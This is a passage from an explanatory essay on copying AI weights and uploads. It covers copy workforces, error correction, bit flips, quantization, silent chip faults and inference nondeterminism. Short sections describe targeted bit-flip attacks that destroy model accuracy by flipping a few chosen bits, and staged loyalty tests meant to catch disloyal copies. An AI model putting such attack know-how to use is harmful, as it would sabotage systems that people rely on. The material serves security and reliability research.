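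Shulman adds that an operator could get more out of each copy by saving an upload's state regularly and finding the moment when it was working best. The operator would start a fresh copy from that moment for each short job and delete it afterward. For longer jobs, the operator could let a copy learn the background first, save it again, and start each part of the work from the new version. Shulman guesses that this might multiply output several times on tasks that take less than about an hour. The gain comes mostly from avoiding tiredness, distraction and sleep, so it would be smaller for an AI that never gets tired. The method would also mean deleting enormous numbers of short-lived minds. Shulman's paper is mainly about "superorganisms", groups of related copies whose members would accept deletion for the good of the group.

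Spare copies would make experiments safer. Shulman imagines teaching thousands or millions of copies of one mind by different methods, testing them all, and using the best as the starting point for the next round. An operator could use the same approach with software changes that imitate the effects of drugs or brain surgery. Most of these changes would do harm, but the original would be unaffected and the operator could delete the failures. Sotala warns that some problems might appear only after a long time, so the tests would have to be long. The experiments would also need hardware, because a trial on a million copies means running a million minds, at least for a while.

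Copying could also help an employer judge whether its workers are loyal. Copies made from one saved state start with the same loyalties, so Shulman proposes testing some of them exhaustively, including in staged situations, and applying the results to the others. The employer would replace each copy before its experiences had changed it much. This would work only if the tests were good, because any disloyalty they missed would be in every copy.

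Sotala expects copies with the same goals to co-operate unusually well. In a large group of people, each member is tempted to let the others do the work, since one person's effort makes little difference. Copies that cared only about a shared goal, and did not mind being deleted, would not be tempted in this way, though uploads might well be, because they would inherit human self-interest. Bostrom and Shulman see a political danger in such unity. If someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a country must either regulate their production or give up the rule of one person, one vote.

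### Accepting the copies and doubting the workforce

Some people agree that a digital mind is data and a program, and that computers copy data without loss, but still doubt that copies would cheaply multiply its capability. They question how much it costs to run a copy and how much capability each extra copy adds.

The premise about cost compares running another mind with creating the first one, but an employer compares the running cost with what the mind can earn. Suppose a system cost $10 billion to create and costs $1 million a year to run. The premise holds, since each further copy is ten thousand times cheaper than the first, but nobody would use the system for a job that a person does for $100,000 a year.

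Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) explains how the computation a model uses on each task could limit the number of copies. Training a leading model takes a vast number of chips, which its developer can then use to run copies of it, "millions" of them according to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. But developers can also make a model more capable by having it do more computation on each task. If they reach human level by increasing that computation a hundredfold, the same chips can handle only 1 percent as many tasks at once as if training alone had produced the improvement. The first human-level systems might even cost more than the people they could replace, in which case their owners would have no profits to spend on chips for more copies. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* likewise concludes that developers could run fewer copies at once.

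Estimates of the initial workforce depend on how much each copy costs to run. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* quotes Holden Karnofsky's figure of several hundred million copies running for about a year each, and argues that this is much less plausible if the first human-level systems cost as much to run as OpenAI's o3 model did at its highest setting, about $3,000 per task.

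Hanson, Shulman and Bostrom all say that copies need hardware, and in the wage argument the price of hardware eventually stops the copying. So the disagreement about cost is largely about timing. Forethought describes an initial period in which copies are expensive, and Shulman and Bostrom describe what follows if computing keeps getting cheaper, so both accounts could be right about the same machine a few years apart.

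Even if hardware were free, there would still be doubt about how much copies add. Copies of one mind know the same things and tend to make mistakes on the same questions, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Hanson concedes that "reduced diversity of thought" could put a large family of copies at a disadvantage in creative trades. Experiments with language models support this concern. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), increasing the number of agents running one model from 5 to 40 did not improve their joint forecasts, and the group was equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Mixing two models raised this to about 2.3. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) also found that extra agents of the same kind increasingly repeated one another, while more varied groups did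 better.

However, combining different models does not always improve accuracy much. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared repeated answers from one strong model with answers from a mix of six models of similar quality. Errors were much more strongly correlated among the repeated answers (0.80) than in the mix (0.42), yet the mix was only about 2.7 percentage points more accurate. When the models differed in quality, the weaker ones could outvote the strong one. A copy of the best available mind may therefore be more useful than a different but weaker mind.

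These experiments also test one kind of work, where many agents answer the same question. A thousand copies of Hanson's lawyer could draft a thousand different contracts, and their similarity would not reduce that number, although the same misunderstanding of the law might appear in every contract. Hanson thinks standardised workers might even have an advantage, because clients would know what to expect. Similarity is a more serious concern in research, where a thousand copies might all pursue the same few ideas.

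Bostrom also raises the possibility that a single greater mind would use the available computing power more efficiently than many copies would. In that case, there would be few copies even though they were easy to make.

The table sets these positions beside the claim that a mind's state is too fragile to copy.

| Question | The state is too fragile to copy | Copies multiply cheaply | Copies are exact, but multiplying them is costly |
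|---|---|---|---|
| Can people copy a human-level mind without losing ability? | No, because errors creep in or the state works on only one device | Yes | Yes |
| Does it matter that copies are alike? | They would not be alike for long | Yes, it makes them easy to train, test and trust | Yes, it makes them share mistakes and ideas |
| Is another copy cheap to run? | This matters little if the copy is defective | Yes, or it soon will be | Perhaps not, because hardware is scarce |
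| Would a thousand copies do the work of a thousand people? | No, because each would be worse than the original | Roughly, on jobs that divide into separate tasks | No, they would add less than a thousand different minds |
| What limits the size of the workforce? | The quality of the copies | The hardware that copies can pay for | The price of hardware and the lack of variety |

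## Whether trillions of numbers can be copied without error, and what an error would do

People who expect a digital workforce and people who doubt it would be cheap both assume that computers copy data without loss. Computers can do this, but they have to correct errors along the way. Cables pick up interference, disks wear out and memory cells lose their charge, so a few bits of a very large file will probably arrive wrong. Engineers therefore send a little extra data with the file, which lets the receiving machine find and repair the damage.

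### How a computer finds a wrong bit

The simplest protection is a parity bit. The sender counts the 1s in a group of bits and adds a bit to make the total even. If a bit flips on the way, the total becomes odd, so the receiver can tell that something is wrong but not where.

An error-correcting code also locates the error, by using several parity bits that cover overlapping groups. In a code that Richard Hamming published in 1950, each block of seven bits contains four data bits and three parity bits, with the parity bits at positions 1, 2 and 4. The first parity bit covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, the second covers 2, 3, 6 and 7, and the third covers 4, 5, 6 and 7. The data 1011 become 0110011. If the fifth bit flips, the receiver gets 0110111, in which the first and third groups have an odd number of 1s and the second does not. The parity bits for those two groups are at positions 1 and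 4, which add up to 5, so the receiver flips the fifth bit back. Server memory typically uses a longer code of this kind, with 8 extra bits for every 64 data bits, which corrects any single wrong bit and detects any two.

Longer bursts of damage can defeat such a code, so computers also use checksums. A checksum is a short number that the sender calculates from a block of data, for instance by adding up its bytes and keeping the last few digits. The receiver repeats the calculation and asks for the block again if the results differ. A badly garbled block has roughly a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of passing a good 32-bit checksum, because the checksum has about 4.3 billion possible values.

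A cryptographic hash works in a similar way, but it is much harder to change a file without changing its hash, even on purpose. SHA-256, a common one, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and changing one bit of the file changes about half of those bits. The chance that a randomly damaged file has the same hash as the original is about 1 in 10⁷⁷.

### Copying two terabytes

The 2-terabyte file of a trillion-weight model holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Suppose that the connection gets one bit in 10¹² wrong. A raw copy would then contain about

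1.6 × 10¹³ / 10¹² = 16 wrong bits

Now suppose the sender splits the file into 31,250 blocks of 64 megabytes, each with a checksum. A block has 5.12 × 10⁸ bits, so its chance of containing an error is about 1 in 2,000. About 16 blocks fail the check, and the sender transmits them again. This adds about 1 gigabyte of data, which takes less than a tenth of a second to send at 100 gigabits per second. The chance that one of the 16 arrives damaged again is just under 1 percent, and if that happens the sender retransmits it. Finally, the receiver confirms that the copy is exact by comparing the hash of the whole file with the original's.

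This result doesn't depend on the file's size. A file ten times as large would have ten times as many errors but also ten times as many blocks, so the sender would still repeat only about 0.05 percent of the blocks.

This example assumes an error rate, and real rates can be higher. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites a six-month study from 2007 at CERN, the particle physics laboratory. Its computers wrote about 97 petabytes (97,000 terabytes), and 128 megabytes of that were permanently corrupted. At that rate, a 2-terabyte file would contain roughly 2,500 wrong bytes. Even if each wrong byte fell in a different block, the sender would have to resend only 8 percent of the file.

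Transmission seems to be the safest part of the process. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) monitored 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. (GPUs are the chips that do most AI computation.) They traced silent errors to computation and memory but saw none from communication between chips, probably because those links have several layers of error detection and correction.

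A hash cannot reveal an error that was already in the file when someone computed the hash, so the developer should compute it as soon as training ends and keep it somewhere safe.

### Copies of copies

Errors might still build up if people copy from copies. Suppose that one bit in 10¹⁵ is wrong after all correction and that nobody checks the result. The chance that a 2-terabyte file survives one copy intact is

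(1 − 10⁻¹⁵)^(1.6 × 10¹³) ≈ e^(−0.016) ≈ 98.4 percent

and the chance that it survives 100 successive copies is e^(−1.6), or about 20 percent. On average, the hundredth copy would have 1.6 wrong bits.

If everyone in the chain checks the new file's hash against the original's, about 1.6 percent of copies fail the check and have to be remade. The millionth copy is then identical to the first. The reference hash has to come from the original, because one computed from a received file would not reveal errors already in that file.

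Genomes do not have this protection. In 1971 Manfred Eigen described a limit on how much information a genome can hold at a given mutation rate, now called the error threshold. In the notation of *Quasispecies Made Simple*, a genome has L sites, each of which mutates with probability ν when the genome is copied. The best version reproduces at rate w₁ and every mutant at the lower rate w₂. A copy of the best version has no mutations with probability (1 − ν)^L, so the best version survives only if

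w₁(1 − ν)^L > w₂

When ν is small, this means that

L < ln(w₁/w₂) / ν

If the best version reproduces ten times as fast as the mutants and one site in 1,000 mutates, mutants will replace it once the genome exceeds about 2,300 sites, however large the population is. *Lethal Mutants and Truncated Selection Together Solve a Paradox* explains that this would have limited the length of the earliest genomes.

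The formula assumes that one sequence is best, that all the others are equally fit, and that mutants never mutate back. *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* calls it unrealistic to assume that no mutants are lethal, and warns that whether a threshold exists, and where, depends on such assumptions. According to *Error-threshold exists in fitness landscapes with lethal mutants*, a threshold can exist even when some mutants die.

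At one error per 10¹² bits, an unchecked weight file would average 16 errors per copy (νL = 16). Under Eigen's formula, the intact version would then have to multiply about nine million times as fast as the damaged ones to survive. But the formula assumes that only selection removes errors. Cells proofread new DNA against the strand they are copying, so a mistake in that strand passes to the next generation. An operator with the original file's hash, however, can reject every damaged copy, no matter how well it works, which makes ν effectively zero and removes the limit on L.

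### What one wrong bit does

Checks can fail and people can skip them, so it is worth asking how much harm an error would do. The answer depends heavily on which bit it hits. A common 16-bit format for weights, BF16, has one sign bit s, eight exponent bits that encode a whole number e, and seven fraction bits that encode a whole number m. The weight is

(−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + m/128)

For a weight of 0.015625, s is 0, e is 121 and m is 0. Flipping one bit gives the following results.

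| Bit that flips | New weight | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.015747 | Rises by 0.8 percent |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.023438 | Rises by 50 percent |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.007813 | Halves |
| Sign bit | −0.015625 | Changes sign |
| Highest exponent bit | 5.3 × 10³⁶ | Grows by a factor of 2¹²⁸ |

*RangeGuard* (2026) explains that flipping exponent bit p, counting from 0, changes the stored exponent by 2^p, which multiplies or divides the weight by 2^(2^p). The highest exponent bit is 0 in any number smaller than 2, which includes almost all the weights in a typical network, so flipping it makes the weight enormous. One bit in sixteen is a highest exponent bit, so the unchecked copy with 16 wrong bits would have about a 64 percent chance of containing at least one enormous weight, which could be enough to ruin the model.

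In experiments too, exponent bits are the dangerous ones. *Making Strong Error-Correcting Codes Work Effectively for HBM in AI Inference* (2025) flipped random bits in three models with 3 to 8 billion weights. Flips in the exponent bits quickly destroyed accuracy on two standard tests, while the same rate of flips in the fraction bits did only mild harm.

An error outside the weights also tends to do the most harm when it flips the highest exponent bit. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) ran 2,400 trials on an 8-billion-weight model, each flipping one bit in the cache of intermediate results. The harm generally grew from the lowest fraction bit to the highest exponent bit. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) put errors into the computation itself. One model answered 62.8 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly when the highest exponent bit flipped,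 and between 80.5 and 92.9 percent when any other bit did.

Storing weights as 8-bit whole numbers limits the damage, because there is no exponent and a single flip can move a weight by at most about half of the available range. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) tested a small model, OPT-125M, in this format. In each of 500 trials, it flipped random bits at a rate of 3 in every 10,000, which is 300 million times the rate in the copying example. It then measured perplexity, or how badly the model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as unsure, on average, as if it had to choose among 10 equally likely tokens. Even with this much damage, perplexity stayed close to normal in most trials, but it went above 100 in 26 of them and reached 6,442 in the worst.

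### The few bits and weights that matter most

An attacker who chooses which bits to flip can do far more harm than random errors. *SBFA* (2025) reports that flipping a single bit can bring accuracy close to zero in several models. *BitFlipScope* (2025) cites an attack that cut the accuracy of an 8-bit version of Llama 3 8B from 67.3 percent to zero by flipping three bits.

Most bits on an attacker's list are harmless when flipped alone. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) used five search methods, each picking 64 bits in each of three models. They flipped one bit at a time, measured accuracy on 1,140 multiple-choice questions, and restored the model before the next flip. The table gives totals for all five methods.

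| Model | Accuracy fell by less than a tenth | By a tenth to a half | By half or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 235 flips | 83 flips | 2 flips |
| Gemma-2-2B | 315 flips | 2 flips | 3 flips |
| Mistral-7B | 197 flips | 3 flips | 120 flips |

Llama-2 is more fragile than it looks here, because it scored only 47.1 percent to begin with. Guessing among four options gives 25 percent, so a flip that reduced it to guessing would lower its score by slightly less than half. One search method found 64 bits that each noticeably harmed Llama-2 when flipped, and 61 of them raised its perplexity from 8.4 to more than 1,000. Gemma-2 withstood almost every flip. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models differ partly because some have more extreme values in their intermediate results.

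They also found that the bits that damage a language model can damage image-reading models built from it, without anyone having to search for weak bits again. Copies make this a security problem, because someone who finds a weak bit in one copy has found it in all of them.

*Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared flipping chosen bits with flipping random ones. Accuracy averaged 0.052 after flips from the most harmful group of chosen bits and 0.573 after random flips. The paper describes its experiments loosely, so the exact numbers may not mean much. It also found that damage to the header and metadata, which software uses to read the file, reduced accuracy to zero. This part of a model is as brittle as any other software, but it is small and easy to replace.

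In 2024 researchers reported "super weights", single weights whose removal wrecks a model. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, set the reported weights to zero in five models, between one and six weights in each. Perplexity rose at least several hundredfold in all five. In Mistral-7B, removing one weight out of about 7 billion cut the score on easy science questions from 80.3 to 25.6 percent, which is no better than guessing. Removing two weights from OLMo-7B cut its score only from 73.3 to 60.5 percent, although its perplexity rose from under 10 to 42,024.

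In five other models, removing the two largest weights had no effect. Those models may still have super weights, because Subramanian and colleagues picked the weights by size alone, whereas the original method looked for weights that cause spikes in the network's intermediate results.

They also found evidence that these weights work only in combination with others. When they trained only OLMo-1B's super weights, its score fell from 60.7 percent to about 25 percent. When they instead trained 4,096 random positions in the same layers, it rose to 64.2 percent, though they tried this only once.

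A neural network does have parts that are finely tuned to one another and whose loss does disproportionate damage, but a random error is very unlikely to hit one. If a trillion-weight model had six super weights, 16 random errors would have about a 1 in 10 billion chance of hitting any of them. The highest exponent bit is a much bigger worry for accidental damage, because every weight has one.

### Rounding every weight

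A flipped bit changes one weight, perhaps by a lot, while rounding changes nearly all of them by a little, so rounding is a better test of whether the whole state has to be precise. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number 16.

Rounding to 8 bits usually reduces accuracy very little. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) summarises more than 500,000 evaluations of Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights. Rounding to an 8-bit floating-point format caused no measurable loss of accuracy, while rounding to 8-bit whole numbers reduced accuracy by 1 to 3 percent. Rounding only the weights to 4 bits often preserved accuracy about as well as rounding to 8 bits.

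The rounding method matters a great deal at 4 bits. In *LogbQuant* (2026), simple rounding to evenly spaced values left the tested models answering almost at random, although 8-bit versions nearly matched the originals. *AAAC* (2026) reported much better results from rounding weights in groups of 16. Each group has its own scale, so one unusually large weight reduces precision only within its group. Perplexity rose by 5.7 percent in a Qwen3.5 model with 2 billion weights, 3.7 percent with 4 billion, 3.1 percent with 9 billion and 1.6 percent with 27 billion. A more careful method halved the increase in the largest model to 0.8 percent. At least in this family, rounding did less harm to larger models.

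Rounding a model's numbers to fewer bits occasionally makes it much less accurate. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found that accuracy mostly fell by 1 to 4 percent, but one 8-bit model lost 17 percent on a test of judging film reviews. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B scored 95.3 percent on questions about patient records at 16 bits, 92.1 at 4 bits and only 65.1 at 8 bits. A related model fell from 94.8 percent to 11.2 at 8 bits. Lost precision alone cannot explain why 8 bits did worse than 4, so the particular 8-bit method probably caused the drop. Anyone who makes a rounded copy should test it on the work it will do.

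### When the chip computes wrongly

A perfect copy of the weights can still give wrong answers if the chip that runs it is faulty. Engineers call this silent data corruption: the hardware produces a wrong result, nothing crashes, and no warning appears. (Healthy chips can also differ slightly in how they round, but that is normal behaviour.)

Such chips are rare, but large fleets contain many of them. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 1,000 in every million chips at Google silently miscompute, with a range of 318 to 1,857 across eleven computing platforms. Meta (2025) also reports about one device in a thousand, compared with one in a million for the random bit flips that engineers used to worry about. Google's known defective AI chips gave wrong outputs at a median rate of about one every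 45 days of checking, or 916,000 per billion hours.

These numbers suggest that if a million chips ran copies of a model, about 1,000 would be defective. If each of those produced errors at the median rate, together they would give around 22 wrong results a day. That would hardly matter next to the mistakes that the models make on healthy chips, although a few defective chips produce errors far more often than the median.

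Training is more exposed, because thousands of chips work on one set of weights and an error on any of them can spread to the rest. Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 training to silent corruption, and Google estimated that it happened every week or two during Gemini's training. Lei and colleagues at ByteDance confirmed 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, or about one every eight days for a run on 10,000 GPUs. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure.

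Faulty chips are hard to find because they usually work. Lei and colleagues ran a small training program 50 times on a GPU they knew was faulty, and it went wrong once. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 23 defective GPUs, also at ByteDance, reports that standard stress tests miss over 60 percent of such chips. About 40 percent of the faults appeared around a year after the GPUs entered service, so testing GPUs only when they are new is not enough. In one case, engineers started ten training runs from the same saved state on the same machines, and six showed sudden jumps in the training error, at different points each time.

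Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, measured how these faults affect a model. They trained identical models on each of 15 machines that had failed a cloud company's tests and on a healthy machine. The error in the gradient, which is used to calculate how to change the weights, was at most 5.1 percent of the gradient's correct size at any one step. The weights gradually moved away from those on the healthy machine, but the training error stayed almost identical.

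They then gave an existing model further training on question-answering tasks. Most of the faulty machines produced models that scored about as well as the healthy machine's model. Their answers differed from that model's no more than if the training data had been put in a different order. But on one faulty machine the training error jumped near the end, and the finished model scored zero on a test where the healthy machine's model scored 90.8 percent.

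Experiments that flip bits are only a rough guide to such faults. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults inside a GPU and found that single-bit flips made up a minority of the wrong results. The rest included zeros, infinities and values that are not numbers.

Computing errors are also harder to check for than copying errors. A copied file can be checked by comparing its 256-bit hash with the original's, but a new calculation has no known answer to compare with, so the surest test is to do it again, preferably on another chip. Zheng and colleagues do this by replaying suspect training steps on two groups of machines and comparing hashes of the results. Hashing only what passes between chips slowed the replay by 4.3 percent, while hashing after every operation made it take almost eight times as long. Lei and colleagues built a system that checks a sample of the calculations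 during training and slows the run by less than 1 percent.

Memory falls between the two cases, since it holds data that should not change. Zheng and colleagues found that error-corrected memory was not the source of the faults they observed, but Lei and colleagues found one flipped bit in a GPU's memory that error correction had missed. An operator who keeps a model loaded for months might therefore want to check its weights against the hash occasionally.

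If a chip makes an error while running a finished model, it spoils some of the output but normally leaves the stored weights unchanged, so the operator can move the instance to another machine. An error during training changes the weights. The developer then computes the hash from the damaged weights, and every copy reproduces the damage. This is a good reason to test the model before copying it, but the copies are no worse than the original. A system that kept learning while it worked would risk such damage for as long as it ran.

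### What is left of the fragile-state argument

The first two premises of the fragile-state argument are that the state is finely tuned and that small errors do disproportionate damage. Both are partly true of digital systems. A few weights are essential, and flipping the wrong exponent bit can ruin a model, but most weights can be rounded without much harm and most random errors have little effect.

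The third premise, that copying introduces errors, is true only of unchecked copying. With checksums and the original hash, an operator can make a bit-exact copy of a file of any practical size, and can then copy that copy just as exactly. The argument therefore fails even if the first two premises are right, because the fragility of the state matters only if the copy contains errors.

The fourth premise, that nobody understands the state well enough to repair it, is true but hardly matters for copying, since a computer can replace a bad block with a good copy. It matters more in training, where there is no intact file to compare with and engineers may spend weeks looking for a software bug when the cause is a faulty chip.

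Fragility matters more in practice when people deliberately make inexact copies to save memory. The rounding experiments measured accuracy and text prediction, but not dispositions. An operator who needs a copy to keep the original's dispositions can test whether it does, or pay for the extra memory and copy every bit.

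## Whether identical copies behave identically

An operator can confirm that two weight files are identical by comparing their hashes, but two servers that load those files may still give different answers to the same question. One reason is random sampling, which the operator can switch off by setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the highest-scoring token. The answers often differ even then. These remaining differences come from the way computers add numbers, not from damage in copying, since the original model also gives different answers when asked the same question twice.

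### Why the order of addition matters

Most of the numbers in a neural network are floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company published in September 2025, explains the consequences with three-digit decimals. The sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, but a computer that keeps only three digits has to round it to 1250. Since the computer rounds after every addition, the order can change the total:

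(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

A 64-bit floating-point number holds about 16 significant digits, so adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ gives 10²⁰, and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0. If the computer subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, the result is 0.1.

Language models use less precise numbers, so the order of addition can change the total even when the numbers differ much less in size. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, the common 16-bit format. Just above 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so adding 1 rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that rounds down to 1 again. In a 32-bit format, both orders give the same total.

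Unlike the errors of a faulty chip, both results are correct by the rules of the format.

### How a busy server changes an answer

The operations that a language model normally uses to produce text add numbers in a fixed order, as long as the whole calculation has the same size and shape. When Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, every bit matched each time. For inference, the lab rejects the common explanation that answers differ because a GPU's many cores finish in an unpredictable order and add their results as they arrive.

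To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch keeps changing. The fastest way to organise a long sum depends on that size. In a large batch, each core can work through a whole sum alone. In a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds the parts. The number of other people using the service therefore affects how the server rounds the numbers used to compute a user's answer.

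A change in rounding usually doesn't affect which token the model picks, because one token scores far higher than the rest. But if two tokens are nearly tied, the change can reverse their order, and the rest of the text may then change too.

Yuan and colleagues give an example in which one run continued with "know" and another with "have". In the first run, "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In the second, "have" was ahead by 46.65 percent to 46.64 percent. This shift of several percentage points probably came from a single rounding step in one token's score. The first pair of probabilities corresponds to a difference of 0.125 between the two tokens' scores, which is exactly the gap between neighbouring BF16 numbers from 16 to 32.

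Mixture-of-experts models have another source of variation. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) explains that an expert may have limited capacity, so which experts process your token can depend on what other users have sent.

Thinking Machines Lab measured the overall effect by giving a model with 235 billion weights the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, at a temperature of zero. The model produced 80 different texts, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". Both versions were true, since Queens is part of New York City.

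The company then rewrote the relevant operations to add in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were now identical.

This made the software slower. In a separate test, a smaller model on one GPU produced 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens each. This took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with the first repeatable version, and 42 with an improved version, which was 62 percent longer than the ordinary software took. The company had not put much effort into speed. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34 percent in SGLang, a program for serving models. SGLang also lets users set a seed, the starting point for the random-number generator, for each request, so they can repeat an answer exactly even with random sampling.

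Some operations slow down more than the average. *CoRun* (2026) measured slowdowns of 2.1 to 5.6 times in three of them. It argues that software does not need to add numbers in the same order at every batch size. Its method schedules and pads the work so that the calculations keep the same shape.

### How much of a test score is rounding luck

Rounding differences can also change a model's test scores. Yuan and colleagues tested four models at a temperature of zero in 12 settings, covering every combination of two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 questions. The largest effect was on a reasoning model with 7 billion weights taking the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the settings, so the gap between the best and worst settings must have been larger. The length of its answer to a given question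 also varied, with an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens.

The contest has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. Suppose that rounding is a matter of luck, and that the model gets question i right with probability pᵢ in any given setting, independently of the other questions. The standard deviation of its score is then

σ = √(Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / 30

If the model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, σ is √7.5 / 30, or 9.1 percentage points. This is the largest σ that this kind of luck can produce, and it is almost exactly what Yuan and colleagues measured.

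Luck could explain the whole effect, even if no setting made the model any better or worse. This wouldn't require all 30 questions to be coin tosses for the model, which would be odd. A standard deviation estimated from 12 results is imprecise, and a true value anywhere between about 6.5 and 15.5 points would be consistent with the estimate. The true value would be 6.5 points if half the questions were coin tosses and the model always got the same result on the others.

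Results from a longer test support this reading. The same model's scores on the 500-question MATH500 had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points. If some of the settings had really made it nine points worse at mathematics, those scores would probably have varied more.

Reasoning models varied more than the others, probably because their answers are much longer, which gives rounding more chances to change a token. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation on the contest disappeared. Yuan and colleagues recommend 32-bit arithmetic for anyone who runs a test only once. Otherwise, they recommend running the test several times with random sampling and reporting the average with error bars.

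### Getting the same bits from different chips

Even without the effect of batch size, copies can behave differently on different hardware. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) points out that splitting a model over a different number of GPUs changes the results. GPU generations also differ in how they organise sums and in how their tensor cores, the circuits that do most AI arithmetic, round numbers. NVIDIA does not officially document this rounding.

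In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), Cooper, Jeong and colleagues tested three models of up to 8 billion weights on three generations of NVIDIA GPU, the A100, L40S and H100. They used four tests and a temperature of zero. With ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, the output text differed on at least one GPU for between 31 and 100 percent of the problems in each test. LayerCast, a method from Yuan and colleagues that stores weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32, reduced that share to at most 0.51 percent.

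More precision makes a different text less likely but cannot rule it out. Cooper and colleagues measured the gap between the top two scores in 2.6 million token choices. About 1 percent of the gaps were below 0.1, so in those cases the leading token was at most about 10 percent more likely than the runner-up. About one in 10,000 was below 0.001. For small x, the chance of a gap below x is roughly ρx, where ρ was between 0.06 and 0.17 depending on the model.

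Suppose that moving to another GPU changes the gap by d. The change reverses the two tokens only if it is larger than the gap and in the right direction, so the chance of a reversal is about

p = ρd/2

and the chance that a text of L tokens diverges somewhere is

1 − (1 − p)^L

With 16-bit arithmetic, the median change was 0.063. If ρ is 0.1, p is about 0.003, and a 1,000-token text has about a 96 percent chance of diverging. With LayerCast, the median change between the A100 and L40S was 0.000018, which lowers that chance to about 0.09 percent. Making the arithmetic ten times as precise makes reversals about ten times rarer, but no level of precision eliminates them.

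Cooper and colleagues therefore fixed the order of addition itself. Their system, ReproFuse, replaces the calculations in the linear layers, where the model multiplies lists of numbers by its weights. These layers do most of the model's arithmetic. ReproFuse works as follows:

1. It reads the 16-bit weights and converts them to 32 bits inside the processor.
2. It avoids the tensor cores and uses only a standard multiply-and-add instruction, whose result an international standard specifies down to the last bit.
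3. It divides each long sum into segments according to the size of the calculation, without regard to the type of GPU. For batches of up to 64 requests, the batch size makes no difference either.
4. It adds the segments in a fixed order, without waiting to see which core finishes first.

It also turns off autotuning, in which software times several methods and keeps the fastest. When Cooper and colleagues ran the same search on all three GPUs, it picked the same method on every GPU for only three of nine calculations.

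The outputs of the linear layers were then identical, bit for bit, on all three GPUs. But without the tensor cores, these calculations took 2.4 times as long when the model was generating text and 5.6 times as long when it was processing the prompt. ReproFuse as a whole was still 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, partly because it moves half as much weight data. LayerCast also runs without the tensor cores, though, so this comparison does not show that repeatability can be achieved without slowing the model down.

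ReproFuse does not cover attention (the step that combines information from earlier tokens), the encoding of each token's position, normalisation (which rescales the numbers between layers) or the final choice of token. Only one text in the experiment still differed between GPUs. The result of attention on the H100 differed by about 0.00000006, which eventually changed one token at a point where two were exactly tied. All three GPUs still produced the same final answer. Whether the method would work across chips from different manufacturers is an open question.

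A change of date caused one difference between GPUs that looked like a hardware effect. The template for Llama 3.2 puts the current date into the model's hidden instructions, so when a round of tests ran past midnight, some GPUs received a different prompt from others. This alone produced differences of up to 37.6 percent between GPUs in tests where there would otherwise have been none. Cooper and colleagues solved the problem by setting a fixed date. The date is part of the running state, so comparing weight files would not reveal a difference in it.

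### The same model from different companies

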